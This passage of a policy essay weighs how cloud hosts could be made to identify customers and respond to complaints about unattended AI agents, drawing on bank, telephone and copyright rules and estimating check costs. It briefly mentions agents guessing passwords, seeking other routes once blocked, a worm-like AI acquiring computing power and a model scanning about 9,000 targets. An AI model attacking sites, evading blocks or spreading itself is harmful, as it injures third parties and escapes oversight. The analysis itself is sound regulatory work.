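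If these bank reporting rules applied to hosts, a host would have to report an attack but would have no duty to stop the server. Suppose an agent spent a week guessing passwords. On the first day, the host would open a file on the customer, compare the traffic with the customer's stated purpose, and telephone the police because the attack was still going on. It could then leave the server running, just as a bank can keep an account open after filing a report, sometimes at the police's request. The host could be fined for failing to report, but not for letting the agent continue all week. It would not be liable for a mistaken report. The secrecy rule would make it awkward to warn an honest customer whose server had been hijacked.

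Banks can be penalized for reporting too little but not for reporting too much, which encourages them to report a great deal. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, published a survey of 19 of them. In one year, those banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement.

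Banks would like to file fewer reports, and the 4% figure leaves out investigators who search the database without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2020 that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The reports seem to work well when investigators already have a name to look up. They are less useful for alerting investigators to new problems, which is what the ticket shop needs.

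Hosts would also have less information than banks, which see the amount, date and parties of each payment. Most of what a host sees is encrypted traffic. If one in 25 alerts at a bank is worth reporting, the share at a host would probably be lower.

Banks also drop customers who aren't worth the trouble. In a GAO survey published in 2018, about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. Some of those customers were surely criminals, but others ran lawful businesses that handle a lot of cash. Account closures became contentious, and in August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to act against politically motivated ones. A host with similar duties might turn away anyone who admitted to running an agent, and customers would soon learn to deny that they were running one.

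### The telephone model

American robocall rules deal with a problem much closer to unattended agents. Software makes automated calls in huge numbers, they pass through several companies, and the caller often hides behind a false number. After Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave telephone companies several duties:

- **Know the customer.** A company must take "affirmative, effective measures" to prevent new and renewing customers from making illegal calls. The FCC leaves it to the company to choose the checks.
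- **Know the supplier.** A company must take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies that pass calls to it aren't sending large amounts of illegal traffic.
- **Help with tracing.** A company must answer within 24 hours when the FCC, the police or an industry tracing group asks where a call came from.
- **Stop bad traffic.** When the FCC notifies a company of suspected illegal calls, the company must investigate and, if the calls are illegal, block them by a deadline.

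Companies must also register in a public database, and others must refuse calls from any company the FCC removes from it. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies. A company that blocks calls in good faith, using reasonable methods, is protected from liability as long as callers can complain about mistakes for free.

In an early case involving AI, New Hampshire voters received calls in January 2024 in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Lingo Telecom carried the calls and, relying on its customer's word, vouched for the caller's right to use the displayed number. It paid $1 million to settle.

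For hosts, tracing may be the most valuable part of the template. If a tracing group received the ticket shop's complaint on Monday morning, the cloud company that owned the internet address would have until Tuesday morning to name its customer. If that customer was a reseller, it would have until Wednesday to name its own customer. The reseller might have collected only an email address, but the group would then know which reseller to report. A host that delayed would risk a fine and eventually removal from the database. Hosts would be protected if they blocked the wrong server, provided they had used a reasonable method and dealt with the customer's complaint.

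The evidence on whether the rules reduce robocalls is mixed. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimates that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, 50.5 billion in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. Much of the early fall came in 2020, when the pandemic closed call centres, before the main rules took effect. The totals also include lawful calls such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, but some people may have given up complaining, and some fraud has moved to text messages.

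The best result came from a narrower action, the FCC's July 2022 order that telephone companies stop carrying calls from one large operation that sold bogus car warranties. Such calls fell by 99%, according to figures from the call-blocking company RoboKiller that the FCC cites. As with Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-1152, cutting off one large source did more than general rules had.

A database like the FCC's would be harder to run for hosts. When telephone companies refuse all calls from a small carrier, its honest customers can move to another carrier. If network companies refused all traffic from a host, every website on its servers would become unreachable at once. A regulator would therefore rarely use this penalty, and foreign hosts would know that.

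### How the templates fit the four duties

| Template | Identification | Declaration | Refusal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | No; authorities can order only data the host already holds | No | No | Yes, after a clear notice |
| Section 512 | No; a subpoena reaches only what the host has | No | Indirectly, through the counter-notice and the repeat-infringer policy | Yes, but only to keep a defence that *Cox* made less valuable |
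| Section 230 | No | No | No | No, though it protects some voluntary action |
| Bank model | Yes, before the account opens | Partly, since the bank must know the account's purpose | Yes, if the bank can't verify the customer | The bank must report, but needn't stop the activity |
| Telephone model | Yes, by methods the company chooses | No | Partly; companies must refuse unregistered carriers | Yes, with a 24-hour limit for tracing |

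A good response duty could combine parts of three of these regimes. The Digital Services Act defines knowledge in a way that a host can apply without a court. Section 512 protects honest mistakes and gives customers a way to object. The telephone rules set a deadline and provide a way to trace activity through chains of resellers. All of these parts would work for a $12 server, and none requires the host to decide whether the customer's software is an agent.

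The bank model is the only one that fully covers identification and refusal, and it comes closest to a declaration duty, but it is a poor model for monitoring. A legislature that wanted hosts to check identities could copy the account-opening rules and leave out the duty to report suspicious activity.

### What a notice about an agent would have to contain

Existing notices are designed for problems that are still there when the host checks. If someone reports a pirated film, the host can open the link and see the film. But by the time the host in the example checks its customer's server at 10 a.m., the agent may have finished with the ticket shop and moved on to reading cinema listings. Even if the attack is still going on, the host sees only encrypted connections.

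But the host can compare the shop's account with its own records of which addresses the server contacted and when, so a useful notice would include details the host can match against those records.

| What the notice gives | In the ticket shop's case | Why the host needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The server's internet address and the ports it used | Several customers can share one address |
| Time | 2:00 to 8:52 a.m., with the time zone | The host may have given the address to someone else since |
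| Conduct | 40,000 login attempts, with an extract from the shop's logs | The host can look for the same connections in its records |
| Authority | A statement that neither the shop nor its head office ordered a test | This rules out the hired security firm |
| Complainant | The name and telephone number of someone who can answer today | The host may have questions, and false complaints need an author |
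| Request | Block traffic to the shop and save a copy of the disk | The host can begin with the step that does least harm |

European notices must already include an explanation, an exact location, a name and email address, and a statement of good faith. The times, the log extract and the statement about authority would be new. The statement about authority resembles section 512's requirement that complainants confirm, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner.

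The notice needn't prove that the attacker is an AI agent, because the shop has no good way of knowing and the host should respond to an ordinary script in the same way. If the shop suspects an agent, that is still worth mentioning briefly, because an agent may react differently when the host blocks it, for example by looking for another route to the shop.

A law would also have to define the scope of the host's knowledge. Under the Digital Services Act, a notice gives the host knowledge of the "specific item" it describes. If the same rule applied to agents, a host told on Monday that an agent was guessing passwords could treat a complaint on Tuesday about the same agent's scam emails as a new matter. It would be better for the knowledge to cover the server and its customer for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. A second well-supported complaint in that time, about any kind of attack, would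 then require a stronger response. After 30 days without one, an operator who had corrected the agent's instructions would have a clean record again.

False notices will probably become more common, since an agent can write thousands of plausible complaints in an hour. Matching the records should expose most invented attacks, but not someone who lured a rival's agent to a website and then reported its visits as an attack. A host therefore shouldn't suspend a server based on the number of connections alone.

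Neither the European act nor section 512 defines "expeditiously" in hours or days. At the rate in the example, each day of delay allows about 137,000 more password attempts. The host can act quickly without shutting the customer down. On Monday morning, it could check its records, block traffic from the server to the ticket shop and copy the disk within an hour or two, then give the customer 24 hours to explain. The block would barely inconvenience an honest customer, who probably has no other business with the shop. A security firm could send its contract, and the victim of a theft could ask for help cleaning the server. If nobody replied, the host would suspend the server on Tuesday.

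## What would the duties cost customers and small hosts?

A response duty costs a host little until someone complains, while identity checks add a cost for every applicant, though nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. Even a small cost per customer matters when a server rents for $5 a month.

### The price of an identity check

Estimates of the price of checking a customer differ by a factor of 3,000, mostly because the amount of human work varies. Stripe has advertised an automated check of an identity document and a selfie for $1.50. For its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department estimated 20 minutes and $39 per customer. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, called that estimate far too low. It cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each review.

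| Basis | Price per check | Months of rent from a $5 server |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check | $1.50 | 0.3 |
| Commerce's estimate | $39 | 7.8 |
| Banks, low end | $500 | 100 |
| Banks, high end | $4,500 | 900 |

The bank figures are a poor guide to hosting, because reviews that take months presumably involve companies with complicated ownership rather than ordinary accounts. A host would more likely automate the check and have a person review doubtful cases. If every applicant gets the $1.50 automated check and one in 20 also needs the $39 review, the average cost per applicant is $1.50 + $39 ÷ 20 = $3.45.

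The next table applies these prices to two invented hosts. Half of each host's applicants become customers, and each customer rents a $5 server for a year.

| | Small host | Large host |
|---|---|---|
| Signups a year | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Revenue from those customers | $150,000 | $30 million |
| Automated checks only | $7,500 | $1.5 million |
| Automated, with one in 20 reviewed | $17,250 | $3.45 million |
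| A person reviews everyone | $195,000 | $39 million |

The middle option would cost both hosts 11.5% of their revenue. If they passed that cost on to customers, the rent would rise from $5 to about $5.58. Most customers could accept that increase, but having a person review every applicant would cost more than the customers pay.

Small hosts suffer more from costs that don't depend on the number of customers. If a lawyer, some software and part of an employee's time cost $50,000 a year, that is a third of the small host's revenue and 0.2% of the large one's. Some honest applicants will also give up when a website asks for their passport. If one in ten does, the small host loses another $15,000, nearly as much as it spends on the checks.

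A declaration duty adds a question to the order form, which costs little unless the host has to investigate the answers. A refusal duty costs about as much as identification if the host must demand proof from everyone who lacks a credential. The cost of a response duty depends on the deadline. A 24-hour limit requires someone to read the abuse mailbox every day, including holidays. A one-hour limit would require someone on duty for all 168 hours of the week. That would take more than four full-time employees, which a host with $150,000 in revenue can't afford.

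### Would the checks be worth the money?

The cloud industry made its main case to the White House in NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023). NSTAC is a committee of company executives who advise the president on telecommunications security. Amazon's security chief wrote the report with the chief executive of Broadcom, a chip and software company, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*.

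The committee argued that the attackers who worry investigators most, such as government hackers, are the best at passing as American customers. They could also avoid the check by breaking into someone else's server. Others would buy false identities, expanding the market for those identities, or move to hosts abroad, where American investigators have less power. The committee feared that Chinese cloud companies would gain the most from customers who left.

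These companies would have to pay for the checks, so their scepticism isn't surprising. But the committee also heard from a government official who had no data on whether the checks would be useful. The Danish domain registry's experience is better evidence than either side had. It suggests that strict checks deter people who need many cheap registrations, but it doesn't refute the committee's point about skilled attackers.

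A senior Biden administration official replied that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are. Banks and sellers of aircraft parts do, but many businesses sell cheap things to strangers.

Egan and Heim's proposed threshold better answers the complaint about cost. They suggest setting it around the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost $50 million by one estimate, and a check would add very little to the costs of a company spending that much. But small agents fall far below this threshold, and Egan and Heim warn that one low enough to cover all AI models would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

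In a footnote, the paper considers an AI that spreads like a computer worm and tries to acquire computing power. It calls for hosts to make sure anyone who gets access is a legitimate legal entity. This is close to a refusal duty, but the paper's threshold would exempt an agent that copied itself to cheap servers.

Asad Ramzanali's national-security argument applies better to small servers. In *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), he proposes that Congress order Commerce to finish the 2024 rule within 90 days and drop the rule's reports on AI training. The identity checks on foreign customers would remain, with no minimum size. Michael Daniel, a former official, told The Record that the cost might be justified because criminals and foreign hackers use American servers, but he wondered whether something cheaper would work.

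Some of Ramzanali's supporters cite a different danger. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, by a researcher at the Center for a New American Security in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Shenzhen University used restricted Nvidia chips through AWS. Reuters discovered this in Chinese procurement documents. The case is a good reason to identify customers who rent advanced GPUs, but it isn't a reason to identify those who rent a $5 server without one. For small servers, the argument has to rest on hacking, where NSTAC's objection about skilled attackers is strongest.

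### The Cato Institute's case against broad checks

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against broad know-your-customer (KYC) requirements in AI. It says they depend on the assumptions that regulators can identify the risky transactions, that milder measures would not be enough, that the data will stay safe, and that detection will lead to useful enforcement.

It gives the example of an AI lab that must ask a business customer how many of its accounts will do cybersecurity work and what that work involves. Routine software updates could count as cybersecurity, and a lab that faces penalties for missing a dangerous customer would report every borderline case. Someone testing a rural hospital's defences might type the same request as a member of a ransomware gang. The criminal would lie about the work that an honest customer would disclose, so the checks would "filter for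 candor, more so than criminality".

According to Cato, the American bank rules cost $59 billion in one year and generated 28 million reports, but led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The last figure understates the rules' usefulness, because other agencies use the reports too. Still, the cost is enormous, and Congress has repeatedly tried to reduce the paperwork with little success.

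When applied to hosts, this argument is strongest against a declaration duty. A host has even less information than an AI lab for checking what a customer declares. Attackers would also have reason to steal the declarations, which could show which companies run unattended agents and what those agents can access. A yes-or-no answer and the principal's name would reveal much less than a description of each agent's work.

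The argument is weaker against keeping some record of who rented a server. Cato suggests tougher penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security as alternatives to KYC. Tougher penalties are unlikely to deter people who don't expect to be caught, and a host's records may be the only way to find them.

Cato accepts identity checks when a lab gives a few partners early access to its most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic already run similar checks for their restricted cybersecurity models. A company that sells cheap servers to a million people is in nearly the opposite position.

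### Journalists and dissidents

Some people have good reasons to rent a server without giving their name. One of NSTAC's briefers warned that people under authoritarian governments might avoid American hosts for fear that their own security services would learn who they are.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group that supported the goal of the 2024 proposal, was also concerned about its effect on Americans. An American driving licence doesn't prove citizenship or permanent residence, because visitors can get one too. The group therefore expected hosts to ask for passports, green cards or birth certificates, and to keep copies in case an auditor wanted evidence. It considered journalists, dissidents and people who often travel abroad for business particularly vulnerable.

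The reply in Issues in Science and Technology is that KYC would reveal who the customers are, not what they store. This may satisfy a company that is training a model, because its data is secret but its name is usually public. But a dissident who publishes a blog on a $5 server needs to hide their name, which KYC would reveal.

Customers' privacy also depends on who can see the records. The researcher in Issues in Science and Technology wants hosts to share customer information with the government. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the Stored Communications Act generally requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant first. If hosts released the information only when served with one of these, American investigators could still trace an attack. That would give customers some protection, but not against a thief who copied the records.

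### When identity documents leak

In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that attackers had broken into a customer-support contractor's systems. The breach may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the users had sent to appeal decisions about their age. A year earlier, 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, which checks identities for large online services, had left an employee's login details online for more than a year. The login gave access to people's identity documents, though AU10TIX said it had found no sign of misuse.

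Using a contractor therefore doesn't remove the risk, and a contractor that serves many hosts is a more attractive target than any single host. The Discord case also shows that appeals need special care, because even if an automated check deletes its images at once, a customer who disputes the result may email the same document to a support desk, which keeps it.

The longer a host keeps customers' documents, the more a thief can steal. The 2024 proposal would have required hosts to keep records for two years after a customer leaves. If the large host in the table, which gains 500,000 new customers a year, kept a copy of each customer's documents that long, it would hold about 1.5 million people's documents at any time. If it deleted each copy a week after the check, it would hold fewer than 10,000.

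The Center for Democracy & Technology asked the Commerce Department to require prompt deletion of documents that prove American status, and to shorten the two-year retention period for foreigners' records. A host could keep a note that the customer passed, with the name and date. It could not re-examine a deleted document that later turned out to be forged, but that seems an acceptable loss.

### Cheaper designs

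The table shows estimated yearly costs for the small host, at $3.45 per check. The estimates assume that 5% of applicants go over a spending limit, 10% ask the host to lift a network limit, and half bring an attestation, meaning a bank or other organisation vouches for them.

| Design | Checks a year | Cost of checks | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everyone | 5,000 | $17,250 | Privacy of every customer |
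| Check above $50 a month | 250 | About $860 | Nearly all agents in the API setup |
| Check before lifting a network limit | 500 | About $1,700 | Agents that do harm with little traffic |
| Accept attestations, check the rest | 2,500 | About $8,600, plus any fees | Independence from whoever attests |
| Keep records, check nobody | 0 | None | Any chance to stop a false account at signup |

The cheapest way to check only some customers is to set a spending threshold, but this selects the wrong ones. Banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and some people split their deposits to stay below that amount, which Congress then made a crime. Egan and Heim expect customers to split computing projects in the same way, and want hosts to share information to catch them. A customer running one small agent could stay below the threshold without splitting anything.

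Limiting network activity would target the harm more directly. A host could restrict how many outside addresses a new server contacts each day until the customer passes a check. This could have interrupted the Anthropic model that scanned about 9,000 targets. It wouldn't stop an agent guessing passwords at a single ticket shop, so the host would also need to limit repeated connections from the server to one address. A dissident's blog would rarely reach either limit, because its server mainly receives connections from readers.

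With attestation, a newspaper could vouch for a reporter, or a bank for its customer, without giving the host the person's name. But somebody would still hold the identity documents and become a target for thieves and governments. If the host checked each credential with the bank, the bank would also learn where its customers rent servers. The bank could avoid this by publishing a list of withdrawn credentials for hosts to download. People without a bank account or an employer willing to vouch for them would still need another way to rent servers.

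Storing records without prior approval costs very little. If a server opens one connection a second and each record takes 50 bytes, 90 days of records come to about 390 MB, which costs less than a cent a month to store at typical cloud prices. Answering legal orders would cost far more. A customer with a stolen card and a VPN could still leave investigators with only false leads. The records may also reveal more about an honest customer than a passport does, because they list every address the server contacted.

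The 2024 proposal would have exempted hosts with a good programme against abuse, an option Kelly and Saade develop in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*. They think identity checks at signup would cost a lot and not reduce risk enough to justify it, and that hosts should monitor accounts for abuse for as long as they are open. Hosts of all sizes would join a consortium and train a shared detection system by federated learning, in which each company trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This could help small hosts, which NSTAC found don't always have basic anti-fraud tools. The system might detect an agent that behaved like earlier attackers, but an agent that paid its $5 and sent ordinary emails would give it nothing to flag.
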